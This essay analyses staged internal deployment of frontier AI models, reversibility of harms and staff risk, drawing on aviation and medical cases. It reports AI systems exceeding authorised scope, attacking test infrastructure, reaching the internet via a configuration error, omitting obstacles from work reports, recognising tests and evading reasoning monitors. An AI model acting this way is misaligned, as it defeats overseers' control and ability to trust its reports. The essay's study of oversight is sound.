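Anthropic added an early stage for Claude Mythos Preview, a 24-hour review before it gave staff wide access on 24 February 2026. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an entry in an online AI wiki, the checks included trying to get the model to smuggle out its own weights and looking for signs that it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. During the review, the model was not available in the company's agent tools, where it could have acted on internal systems.

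The review had a clear purpose and included people with the authority to say no. But its length was fixed first, which limited the evidence it could gather. Apparently, no one had also set a threshold in advance that would have denied staff access.

Anthropic's expansion of access to Claude Mythos Preview was less orderly than a series of separate stages. According to the system card passage reproduced in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the company found the model so reliable that it came to use it broadly, often with more permissions and less frequent human involvement than earlier models had. This is a natural way to use a reliable tool, but it meant that the possible damage from a failure grew along with the staff's confidence. Failures were rare enough that confidence could grow for weeks between them. A developer that wanted to keep the stages separate would treat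 unsupervised use as its own stage and require separate evidence that the model was ready for it.

On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and Project Glasswing, a programme for selected organisations to use it for defence. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Anthropic did this because it feared that attackers would use such models against the software behind banks, hospitals and power grids, and wanted defenders to find and patch the flaws first. The partners ran the model against their own systems. According to the newsletter writer kenhuangus, it found long-standing flaws in OpenBSD and Linux, two operating systems that much of the internet depends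 on, and their maintainers patched them.

Glasswing resembles the fourth step in the table, but it served to delay wider release. The delay was useful because defenders used the time, leaving fewer holes for attackers to find each week. It did not produce evidence that the next group of users would be safe. The main fear was misuse, and the partners were chosen because they would not misuse the model, so even a long trial with them would show almost nothing about what criminals might do with it.

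Anthropic restricted the model even though its safety policy did not require it to, which speaks well of the company's caution. The weakness of a voluntary restriction is that no rule sets the conditions for lifting it.

### The Astra models

OpenAI had more of its rules in writing. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold can't go to customers until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the safeguards must also cover its development, whether or not the company intends to release it. The Critical rule therefore restricts the company's own use of a model, which a rule about release would not.

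The gate came into use on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI extended its monitoring from training and evaluation to everything Astra did with tools, and required work with the model to follow its strictest isolation rules. On 18 August it had yet to move a significant number of Astra jobs to more secure systems, and was giving priority to safety research. Monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

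The confirmation came on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the host computer. It had also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in a test built from 20 recent flaws in a browser component.

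In the same post, OpenAI judged that its safeguards were good enough for release. Part of its evidence was a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, which gave an agent a very hard hacking task and the opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the infrastructure in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement on a test for a known failure. On 9 September, OpenAI added to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. This caveat would have been more useful before the release began on 3 September.

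Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that some cybersecurity customers got a filtered version of the model that day, with other paying customers to follow. Users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan did not get access. OpenAI was widening access more slowly to a version with fewer refusals, which had the most advanced hacking abilities. It limited that version to a small group of testers and planned to expand the group later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

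On 28 September, a day before its annual developers' conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The model was less prone to give up on hard tasks than its predecessor. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its authorised scope and in telling users what it had done, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. She described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope, since a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is also more likely to bypass one it should have respected.

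Then in November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card passages that thezvi quotes, the company found that the model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Poor reporting was one of the two faults that had held back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may well have been better at reporting than GPT-6.1, though worse than GPT-6. But OpenAI hasn't published a figure for the standard a model must meet, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met it or OpenAI lowered it.

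The same card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. The first step in widening access depends on tests and the second on monitors, so the developer would learn less from both steps about this model than about the one before.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, sets out the company's whole procedure in three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. In research, models train without live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Before staff may use a model for practical work, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. OpenAI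 acknowledges that the risk then rises, because staff can connect the model to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, and more depends on the model's own good behaviour.

Before release, OpenAI runs further safety tests, has outside parties test its most capable models, and reviews the alerts from internal use. Reviewing these alerts makes the staff's experience a formal part of the case for release, which is close to what supporters of developers going first have asked for. OpenAI names the kind of evidence it wants but apparently sets no minimum amount, so a team could technically follow the procedure with only three days of internal use and no alerts.

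### What makes a stage more than a delay

A stage is useful only if its result could change what happens next. Someone has to decide beforehand which result would stop the rollout, and the stage has to involve enough use for that result to appear if the fault exists. The person who decides whether to stop should not be responsible for launching on time, and a decision to stop has to actually remove access.

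Drug trials come closest to fixing the criterion beforehand, because the protocol specifies the reaction that ends the dosing. OpenAI's Critical threshold served a similar purpose for Astra. The company wrote it down before the model existed and accepted large delays when the model seemed to cross it. But the threshold determines only when safeguards are necessary. Whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk is a matter of judgement. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that OpenAI may also adjust its standards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, though the company promises to do so cautiously and openly. Anthropic seems to have had no such criterion for Mythos Preview, either for staff access or for Glasswing.

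More precise criteria are possible. In September OpenAI proposed training guidelines that include thresholds for blocking a model that recognises too often that it is being tested. But the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats a full safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe) as something to build towards. The company thinks it will be hard to make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

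Anthropic's six weeks with Mythos Preview involved enough use to detect rare failures of the kind that coding work can provoke, since its monitors could measure rates of a few per million. Its 24-hour review involved too little use to find them. OpenAI hasn't published how many staff used Astra or how many tasks they gave it, so outsiders can't judge how much it would mean if staff reported no problems.

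In both AI cases, the decision-makers had a launch date to meet. At Anthropic, research leaders lifted the restriction on staff access. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. Inc. Russia, relaying an Axios investigation based on more than two dozen sources, reports that some researchers at both companies fear commercial interests and competition could influence release decisions. But OpenAI shelved its flagship GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its developer conference, when doing so was likely to displease developers. This shows that leaders with a launch date can still decide to withhold a model, at least while the public is watching them closely.

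Outsiders have begun to look at the intermediate steps. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine models in training and internal use, including some that the company has not released, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They will report what they find, but OpenAI still decides whether to release a model. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the internal Slack. The DMV also had only a partial view of Cruise, but unlike these organisations it could take away a permit.

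Both companies did have the power to stop, and OpenAI has used it repeatedly. It paused its staff's use of the long-running model. Then, from 20 September to 1 October, it paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, after monitors caught one using a configuration error to get limited internet access. In that case the developer noticed the problem first and stopped its own internal work, as the second premise requires. With GPT-6.1 Astra, it stopped only the next step. OpenAI did not say whether its staff would go on testing the model, and Jain said that the bar is "extremely high" for models that go to users.

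## Which harms can be undone

A developer that can stop a model within a minute still has to deal with whatever the model has already done. The fourth premise of the argument for going first is that the developer can contain or undo this harm. Sandboxes and staged access are ways of containing it. Whether anyone can undo it is harder to judge, partly because people call a harm "reversible" when they mean quite different things:

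- Withdrawing access means that whoever was using a system can no longer do so.
- Restoring an earlier state means putting a program, file or machine back as it was.
- Compensating a victim means paying for a loss, or doing work to make up for it.
- Removing information from the world means making sure that nobody who shouldn't have it still does.

Withdrawing access prevents further harm but doesn't repair the harm already done. Compensation usually shifts a loss to the developer without reducing it. If an agent destroys work worth $1 million and the developer pays the owner $1 million, the work is still gone and the developer has lost $1 million. A harm is reversible only if putting it right costs little compared with the harm itself, so compensation rarely makes a harm reversible. It does make the third premise more accurate afterwards, because the developer ends up bearing the cost, though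 the victim never agreed to the risk.

### Five kinds of damage

| Harm | Withdrawing access | Restoring the earlier state | Compensating the victim | Removing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code change | Prevents more faulty changes | Usually quick | Needed if customers lost money or service | Impossible to guarantee if the fault exposed data |
| Deleted data | Prevents more deletions | Possible up to the last backup | Works for data that somebody can recreate | Does not arise |
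| Breached outside server | Ends the attack, if no stolen credentials still work | Possible, but the victim does much of the work | Works for labour and lost business | Impossible to guarantee for copied data |
| Stolen or published weights | Impossible | Does not help | Difficult, because later victims may be hard to identify | Practically impossible |
| Flaw passed on to a successor | Leaves the successor as it is | Possible by retraining, at great cost | Depends on what the successor has done | Requires finding every model and dataset with the flaw |

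Programmers keep a history of their code, so they can often undo a faulty change in minutes, but that doesn't undo what the code did while it was running. If it sent customers the wrong bills, the company still has to correct them, and if it opened a security hole, somebody may already have used it.

Deleted data can be recovered if there is a backup the agent couldn't also delete. An agent with administrator rights over a database may have the same rights over its copies, so the developer has to keep at least one copy that the agent can't access. Even then, any work done since the last backup is lost.

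Hugging Face could rebuild its machines and replace its credentials after the break-in. But deleting the public datasets into which the agents had copied private data could not guarantee that the leak was contained, because someone might have downloaded the data first. Repair also can't begin until somebody notices the harm, which may take a lot of searching. Anthropic had to scan about 481 million transcripts to identify four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

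Model weights are the clearest case of a release that can't be undone, because anyone who has a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission and train it further to remove its safeguards. *Beyond the binary*, a Centre for Future Generations report on openly published models, accepts that nobody can contain them after release. Compensating victims is difficult too. IISD, a sustainability institute, notes in its summary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* that misuse of such models is harder to trace, and a victim who doesn't know which model an attacker used can't easily make a claim against its developer.

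The theft of a model may be less harmful than its open publication if the thief does not share it. But even a thief who agreed to delete the model could not prove they had done so. The harm shrinks as other developers release models with the same abilities, but that may take months, and the thief has the advantage until then.

A model can be stolen before it is released. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the security of frontier AI companies at about level three of RAND's five-level scheme. Security at that level should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a well-resourced state. Some internal models lack the safeguards built into the versions customers use, so a thief could get something more dangerous than any customer can buy. Keeping such a model internal therefore does not rule out irreversible harm.

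If a model passes a flaw on to its successor, the developer can in principle undo this by discarding the successor and training it again from a point before the flaw got in. Somebody must first suspect the older model and work out when the flaw got in, and the retraining may take weeks and a great deal of computing. If the older model wrote some of the training data, staff have to find that data and everything they trained on it. If it only checked the successor, they can repeat the checks by other means, which should take much less time and computing if they kept the records.

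Most of these harms become harder to undo with time. A code change that programmers could easily reverse on the day it was made may have a hundred others depending on it by the end of the year, and a company that keeps backups for 30 days can't use them to recover a lost file if it notices the loss after 60. Whether a harm can be undone therefore depends partly on how quickly the developer notices it.

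### Closing a post after people have read it

The public post by OpenAI's long-running model was a small case of information that nobody could take back. It described a new way of reducing the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step, and the method led to a significant improvement in the contest. OpenAI says it closed the post quickly, but that several contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cite the post, and together they cut the number of training steps from 3,030 to 2,890.

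Another company's AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, wrote one of the six. Prime Intellect, an AI company, was evaluating the model on the contest when the model came across the post, used the idea and credited its source.

OpenAI had withdrawn the contest entry and paused its staff's access to the model. Both measures worked, but the contestants still knew the idea. This seems to have harmed nobody except perhaps OpenAI, which gave away a minor trade secret. If the post had contained a customer's medical records or a method of attack, people who had already read it would still have had that information after the post was closed. OpenAI would also have found it harder to follow what happened next, because criminals don't disclose where they got their information.

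In March 2026, Anthropic staff accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026). The company tried to have copies removed by sending copyright notices to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. TechRadar's *'The irony is rich': Anthropic issues copyright takedown requests* reported that Anthropic wanted more than 8,000 copies removed and that the code had continued to spread. Anthropic later reduced the request to one repository and 96 copies of it, according to a PC Mag story reposted in APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. The first request was apparently too broad, and neither request could remove copies on people's own computers.

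### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed source. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member was a contractor for Anthropic. Hackers had taken information about Anthropic's past practices from Mercor, an AI training company, and the group used it to guess where to find the model.

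In a statement carried by Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. It did not say whether it had noticed anything before journalists asked. The trade site VKTR later wrote that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had revoked the access.

If the reports are right, this was mostly the kind of harm a developer can stop. The group could use the model, but there are no reports that it obtained the weights, so Anthropic could shut it out by changing the credentials. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the users built simple websites and carried out no cyberattacks, and there was no sign that they got beyond the contractor's environment. But for at least two weeks they could have asked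 the model for flaws in widely used software. Anthropic could not have taken back the answers, so the mild outcome depended on what the users wanted.

Withdrawing access also harms legitimate users. In June a US export order shut down other versions of Mythos. Constantin reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) that some early testers of the preview, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, kept their access, but ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost it. A defender that relies on a model to find flaws is worse off without it, even if the order was justified.

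### Why waiting can have a value

When nobody can undo a harm, waiting may be worthwhile even if it is expensive. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry, in separate work the same year, explained why by studying choices between preserving wild land and developing it irreversibly. Somebody who preserves a forest this year can still clear it next year. If better information about the forest's value will arrive in the meantime, keeping that choice open gives preservation an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value.

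The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of an owner who waits one period to learn what a forest is worth before deciding whether to clear it. Clearing it after the wait brings 140 whatever the owner learns. Preserving it brings a total of 320 if the forest proves valuable, but only 60 if it doesn't. The owner can therefore preserve a valuable forest for 320 or clear a less valuable one for 140. Someone who had cleared the forest at the start could never get the 320, and someone who had promised to preserve it for ever would get only 60 if it didn't prove valuable.

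The argument applies only when the outcome is uncertain, the choice can't be undone and there is some chance of learning more. If nobody learns anything during a delay, the delay has no quasi-option value. The argument holds even if the decision maker doesn't dislike risk, because it compares only average outcomes.

*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains that the 1974 papers established the result for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits strictly proportional to the amount of development. Later economists doubted that it held widely for choices of degree, such as how much of a forest to clear. Narain and colleagues argue that it does, with a few exceptions they consider unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reaches a similar conclusion, but finds that the effect fails for people who are very reluctant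 to trade benefits now for benefits later. The original result applies to the choice between releasing a model to everyone and releasing it to nobody, because that choice is all-or-nothing. The value of waiting depends more on the details under staged access, which is a choice of degree.

### Holding a model for one period

Suppose that releasing a model brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it has a hidden defect that would cause harm of 200 after release. Withdrawing the model would not undo the harm. Releasing it now is worth 20 − 0.1 × 200 = 0 on average. Never releasing it is also worth 0, so a developer that had to make a final decision today would have no reason to prefer either option.

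The developer could instead hold the model for one period of internal use, which finds 60 per cent of defects. The developer finds a defect and cancels the release 6 per cent of the time. The other 94 per cent of the time, it releases the model for the second period, which brings an average benefit of 0.94 × 10 = 9.4. In 4 per cent of all cases, the released model has a defect that the staff missed, which brings an average loss of 0.04 × 200 = 8. Holding is therefore worth 9.4 − 8 = 1.4. This is the quasi-option value, because the best the developer could do without waiting was 0.

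Holding the model back gives up 10 in the first period and 0.6 in the second, when some defective models stay unreleased, for a total of 10.6. It avoids an expected harm of 0.06 × 200 = 12. If the developer could reverse the defect's effects for 40, holding the model back would still give up 10.6 but would avoid an expected loss of only 0.06 × 40 = 2.4.

| Case | Release now | Hold for one period |
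|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm of 200 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Harm that the developer can reverse for 40 | 16 | 7.8 |
| Irreversible harm of 200 that may also happen during internal use | 0 | 1.4 − 20q |

With the other numbers unchanged, holding is the best choice only if the harm from the defect is between about 177 and 235. Below that range, the developer should release the model at once. Above it, one clean period isn't enough to justify release, because the remaining 4 per cent chance of a defect is too dangerous.

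The result also depends on how many defects internal use finds. Holding the release is worthwhile only if internal use finds more than about 53 per cent of them. Staff might well manage that for a coding agent that deletes files. They would probably find far fewer of the defects that affect children or people in distress, and the developer could delay the release while learning almost nothing about those.

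A forest does no damage while its owner waits, but a developer learns about a model by running it, which can cause harm. The last row of the table includes this risk. The OECD chapter discusses a similar complication in climate policy, where waiting for better science lets warming and its damage build up. Let q be the probability that a defective model causes the full harm during internal use. Since only a tenth of models are defective, the expected harm is 0.1 × q × 200 = 20q, and holding is worth 1.4 − 20q. That falls below zero once q exceeds 7 per cent, where the overall chance of an internal disaster is only 0.7 per cent, or about 1 in 140.

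This formula adds the internal harm to everything else, as though the developer might still release the model after a disaster. If a disaster always revealed the defect and stopped the release, the limit on q would be about 11 per cent. Either way, a fairly small chance of irreversible harm inside the company cancels the benefit of waiting.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that a developer abandons a defective model. If the developer could instead fix every defect it found, at no cost and in time for the second period, holding would be worth 2 rather than 1.4. The example also leaves out the value of the work the model does for the company during the first period. Including that value would make holding more attractive to the developer.

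The calculation counts all harm equally, whoever suffers it. A developer that expected to pay for only half the damage would treat the defect as costing 100. For that developer, releasing now would be worth 10 and holding only 5.4, so it would release the model even though holding was better overall. Full compensation would correct this incentive, which is a better argument for compensation than the claim that it reverses the harm.

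No one knows the probabilities either, including the chance that a new model has a hidden defect and the share of such defects that the developer's staff will find. The OECD chapter notes that waiting can also improve these estimates. But it describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), which found that quasi-option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. The same may be true of AI, where reasonable people could put the harm in the example at 20 or at 2,000 and reach opposite conclusions.

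Real releases also have many possible defects, some of which do more harm the longer the model is in use. Staff may raise false alarms that delay a good model. A rival may release something equally dangerous in the meantime, in which case holding the model back prevents less harm than it appears to.

The developer partly controls both q and the rate of detection. Limits such as keeping the model off the internet make an irreversible accident less likely, but may hide some defects. If such limits cut q from 10 to 1 per cent and detection falls only from 60 to 55 per cent, the value of holding rises from −0.6 to 0.25, and the limits are worth having. If detection falls to 50 per cent instead, a clean period no longer justifies release, and the developer has to find another way to learn about the model before anyone else uses it.

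## Personal risk to staff and executives

A developer decides how tightly to restrict a model inside the company and how long to delay its release, but other people bear some of the harm from a bad decision. According to the fifth premise, the developer will decide more carefully, and outsiders can trust it more, if it shares the risk. But people make a company's decisions, and they may lose little when the company loses a lot. The premise therefore depends on personal exposure, the risk to the people who build, test or approve a system if it fails.

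### Three claims and four conditions

Applied to a person, the fifth premise makes two claims: bearing the risk gives her an incentive for care, and accepting it gives others a credible signal. People who praise personal exposure often add a third, which overlaps with the third premise, that it is fairer to expose a system's makers than to expose strangers. The claims don't all need the same conditions:

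| Condition | Incentive for care | Credible signal | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the risk | Needed, since nobody guards against a danger she hasn't noticed | Needed, since an ignorant volunteer may accept anything | Needed for consent |
| She can refuse | Needed, unless she can reduce the danger in some other way | Needed, since obeying an order reveals nothing about her beliefs | Needed for consent |
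| She faces the same risk as the public | Needed, or she may guard against the wrong failures | Needed, or the system may be safe only for her | Not needed, if she takes the risk in place of strangers |
| She has no larger stake in going ahead | Needed | Needed | Not needed, since people who profit from a risk have more reason to bear it |

How strongly an executive's use of a system suggests that it is safe depends on what she would have done if she had thought it unsafe. Suppose an observer thinks a system is 80 per cent likely to be safe, and that an executive would use it herself 95 per cent of the time if it were safe but only 20 per cent of the time if it weren't. Seeing her use it should raise the observer's confidence to 95 per cent. If she is so committed to the project that she would use an unsafe system 90 per cent of the time, the observer's confidence should rise only to 81 per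 cent.

### The Gulfstream crash

A Gulfstream G650, a new business jet, crashed during a test flight at Roswell, New Mexico, on 2 April 2011. Its two pilots and two engineers were testing a take-off with one engine at idle to simulate its failure. The right wing stalled, losing lift, and its tip hit the runway. The aircraft slid off the runway, struck a concrete structure and burned. According to the NTSB's *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), the crew could have survived the impact, but all four died from smoke and burns.

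Gulfstream had guaranteed that the aircraft could take off in about 6,000 feet, which required it to climb away at a low speed. The company calculated its target speeds with a method from an earlier model, but regulators had since changed the minimum that the method relied on. On the fatal take-off, the crew was trying to reach 135 knots by a height of 35 feet. After the accident, Gulfstream raised that target to 150 knots.

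Test crews had been overshooting the target speeds for months. One pilot remarked during a flight in February that a faster target would help, but the company never formally considered whether its targets were wrong. Instead, it had pilots try different ways of raising the nose to meet them.

The G650 had also rolled to the right without any command from the pilot during take-offs in November 2010 and March 2011. Both times the right wing had stalled at a smaller angle to the oncoming air than Gulfstream's engineers had predicted. The team blamed the first roll on a pilot who had raised the nose too far. After the second, the pilots suspected a stall while they were still in the cockpit, but they dropped the idea when the data showed that the angle had been below the predicted stalling point. The team blamed a sideways disturbance instead. Gulfstream had used the same prediction to set the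 stall warning, so on the day of the crash the warning was due to go off at 12.3 degrees, but the wing stalled at 11.2.

Each of the two pilots who died had been at the controls during one of the earlier rolls, and the engineer leading the tests, who died with them, had helped diagnose both. Few people could have had a stronger incentive to be careful. A test pilot can halt certification tests by refusing to fly, and these two could presumably have refused as well. But they saw no reason to, because they didn't know where the wing would stall.

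Gulfstream had publicly committed to certification by the third quarter of 2011. Two days before the crash, the FAA's Atlanta office complained to the company about its "overly aggressive schedule". One director told investigators that management had avoided extending the schedule because people would then "take it a little bit easier". The NTSB concluded that schedule pressure, without strong enough checks to offset it, had probably contributed to the wrong speeds and to the superficial review of the rolls. Gulfstream accepted full responsibility for the accident but denied that schedule pressure had contributed. It did concede that an ambitious schedule might have made people reluctant to challenge assumptions.

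The managers who set the schedule were not on the plane, and the vice-president in charge of the G650 had not heard about either roll. Five other team members were following the tests from a trailer, but Gulfstream had not given any of them the job of stopping a test. One of them, who was in no danger, judged the risk better at that moment than the people on the plane. This person twice told the crew that the nose had gone too high, but the lead engineer and the pilot dismissed the warning.

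Gulfstream had thoroughly analysed similar rolls on two earlier models. Its chief test pilot thought this might be because the FAA had taken part in those flights. This is only a plausible guess, because the earlier rolls were also more violent, which could itself explain the closer analysis. If he was right, the presence of an outside observer with no stake in the schedule did more for safety than the crew's fear for their own lives.

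### A regulator flies the 737 MAX

Steve Dickson, a former fighter and airline pilot, took over the FAA in August 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. Three months later, in *Safety Through Integrity, Innovation and People*, he promised not to approve the aircraft's return to service until he had flown it himself and was willing to put his own family on it.

He kept the promise on 30 September 2020. According to the FAA (2020), he took the new pilot training, then flew for two hours, going through several scenarios that demonstrated the changes to the flight-control system. The agency lifted its grounding order that November.

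Dickson's safe landing was practically no evidence that Boeing had fixed the MAX's fault. The aircraft had made roughly 500,000 flights before the grounding and had crashed about once in every 250,000, so on an ordinary trip in an unrepaired MAX he would almost certainly have landed safely and noticed nothing wrong. The staged scenarios were more useful, because an experienced pilot could judge how the aircraft handled when things went wrong, but the FAA's own test pilots had already spent three days on certification flights that summer.

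Dickson told reporters that his flight was separate from the official certification and that he relied on experts for the engineering. In his earlier speech he had said that the decision would rest solely on the FAA's assessment of Boeing's software and the pilot training. Taken literally, this conflicts with his promise to fly first, but the two statements are consistent if the flight could only delay approval. A bad experience would have kept him from signing. Even if the flight went well, approval still required the remaining steps, including a final review of the design documents and a report by a board of experts from several agencies.

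The flight was a weak signal because it put him in so little danger. His statement about his family covered many ordinary flights over many years, which is much closer to the risk the public faces, but nobody could check it. He was more credible because he was a regulator and earned nothing from sales of the aircraft.

### The chief executive in the submersible

Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, faced the same risk as his customers. On 18 June 2023 he was piloting the company's submersible, Titan, towards the wreck of the Titanic when the hull collapsed, killing him and the four people with him. OceanGate charged up to $250,000 for a place on such a dive.

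Rush could have refused to dive, and he had plenty of warning. Titan had a carbon-fibre hull, which was risky because repeated pressure can weaken the material without leaving visible signs. OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, objected to the vessel's condition in writing in January 2018, and the company dismissed him. Outside specialists urged Rush to have an independent body certify the design, but he declined. In July 2022 people on board heard a loud bang as Titan came up from a dive, and the hull's strain readings changed afterwards, but OceanGate kept using the vessel.

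The US Coast Guard concluded in 2025 that OceanGate's design, certification, maintenance and inspection were inadequate, and that the company had threatened staff with dismissal to discourage them from raising safety concerns. This is the opposite of what the incentive claim predicts. Rush had built his business on the belief that the hull was sound, and giving up that belief would probably have ended the business. He underestimated the danger to himself as much as the danger to others.

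The company's record of 13 safe dives to the Titanic in 2021 and 2022 may have encouraged him. But even if each dive had carried the same risk, that record would have ruled out only a failure rate above about 21 per cent, and Titan's hull was getting weaker.

Rush's presence on board gave his passengers no good reason to feel reassured, though it may well have reassured them. Like the executive in the second half of the earlier example, he would have used the system whether or not it was safe. His presence didn't make their exposure fairer either. When he took an earlier version of Titan down to nearly 4,000 metres alone in December 2018, he bore a risk in place of others, but with passengers on board he only added his own risk to theirs.

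### Doctors as their own subjects

Doctors have argued about this difference since 1947, when American judges at the trial of Nazi doctors drew up the Nuremberg Code, a set of rules on human experiments. Its fifth principle forbids any experiment that researchers have reason to believe will kill or disable someone, "except, perhaps," when the doctors running it also serve as subjects. The word "also" suggests that they would take part alongside other people, so the exception seems to treat the doctors' own exposure as a possible excuse for exposing others.

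A doctor who takes part in her own experiment usually understands the danger better than any volunteer and can call the experiment off, so her participation is better evidence than most that the risk is worth taking. But it doesn't reduce the danger to the other subjects, and a doctor with a theory to prove may be as committed as Rush was. The Declaration of Helsinki, the code of research ethics that the World Medical Association adopted in 1964, contains no such exception.

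Taking a risk before asking others to take it is easier to defend. In Cuba in 1900, members of a US Army commission on yellow fever agreed to experiment on themselves before asking anyone else. James Carroll let an infected mosquito bite him and nearly died. Jesse Lazear, who had been working with the mosquitoes, died of the disease. The commission then recruited volunteers, who signed written consent forms. The doctors could now tell them much more about the danger, so their consent was better informed than it would have been a few months earlier.

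In a 2012 survey of the history of self-experiments, the cardiologist Weisse found 465 experiments and eight deaths. The death rate of 1.7 per cent seems low, given that some of these people swallowed bacteria or pushed tubes into their own hearts. But historians are more likely to hear of a self-experiment if it led to a discovery or the doctor was famous, so the true rate could be quite different. Even if the 1.7 per cent figure is accurate, it describes healthy doctors who chose their own risks and knew what symptoms to look for.

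Self-experiments have mostly been useful for showing that something can happen. Barry Marshall drank a culture of *Helicobacter pylori* in 1984 and developed an inflamed stomach, which supported his theory that the bacterium causes stomach disease. A single case couldn't show how often it does so. Similarly, an engineer who finds a failure in an unreleased model learns that the failure can happen, but not how often it will.

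### What AI staff stand to lose

Almost no one at an AI company risks their life by using a model at work. Staff may lose code, data or months of research, and some of their reputation if the failure becomes public. The company can lose more. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, during the July incident that also hit Hugging Face. The risk of such losses evidently didn't make OpenAI careful enough to prevent them, though it may have taken more precautions than it would have with nothing at stake.

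The losses staff face also differ from the public's. An engineer whose agent deletes her files will want to prevent that failure. She is much less likely than a lonely teenager to take a chatbot's advice about self-harm, and nothing in her own work will push her to prevent that harm. Personal risk therefore makes staff more careful about the failures that hurt technical workers, which internal use is already best at finding.

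Many staff also gain financially from going ahead with a release. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in a single sale. Employees who own shares can lose money if a release fails, but no more than their shares are worth. Suppose an engineer's shares are worth $2 million, a launch on time would raise their value by 10 per cent, and a serious failure would wipe them out. She gains on average from launching on time as long as the chance of failure is below about 9 per cent, however many people the failure would hurt.

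Shares can also make it expensive to object. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a group of current and former OpenAI employees complained in 2024 that the company used restrictive non-disparagement agreements to stop workers from voicing concerns. One of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign such an agreement when he left, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later said that former staff could keep their shares. His refusal was a stronger signal than most executives' assurances because he expected to lose money by it. But it signaled worry, and staff who are content have no way to show their contentment at a similar financial cost.

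AI executives would die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, but so would people who have never heard of their companies, so sharing this risk doesn't set executives apart. Some people still find it reassuring, because they doubt that executives would build something they expected to kill their own children. But an executive who thinks a rival will build the system anyway may believe that holding back would hardly make her safer. If her decision raises the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 10.1 per cent, her incentive to hold back comes only from the extra 0.1 percentage points, while her shares, salary and place in history depend on going ahead. Sharing the risk also doesn't make it fair, since most of the people exposed never agreed to it and will see little of the profit.

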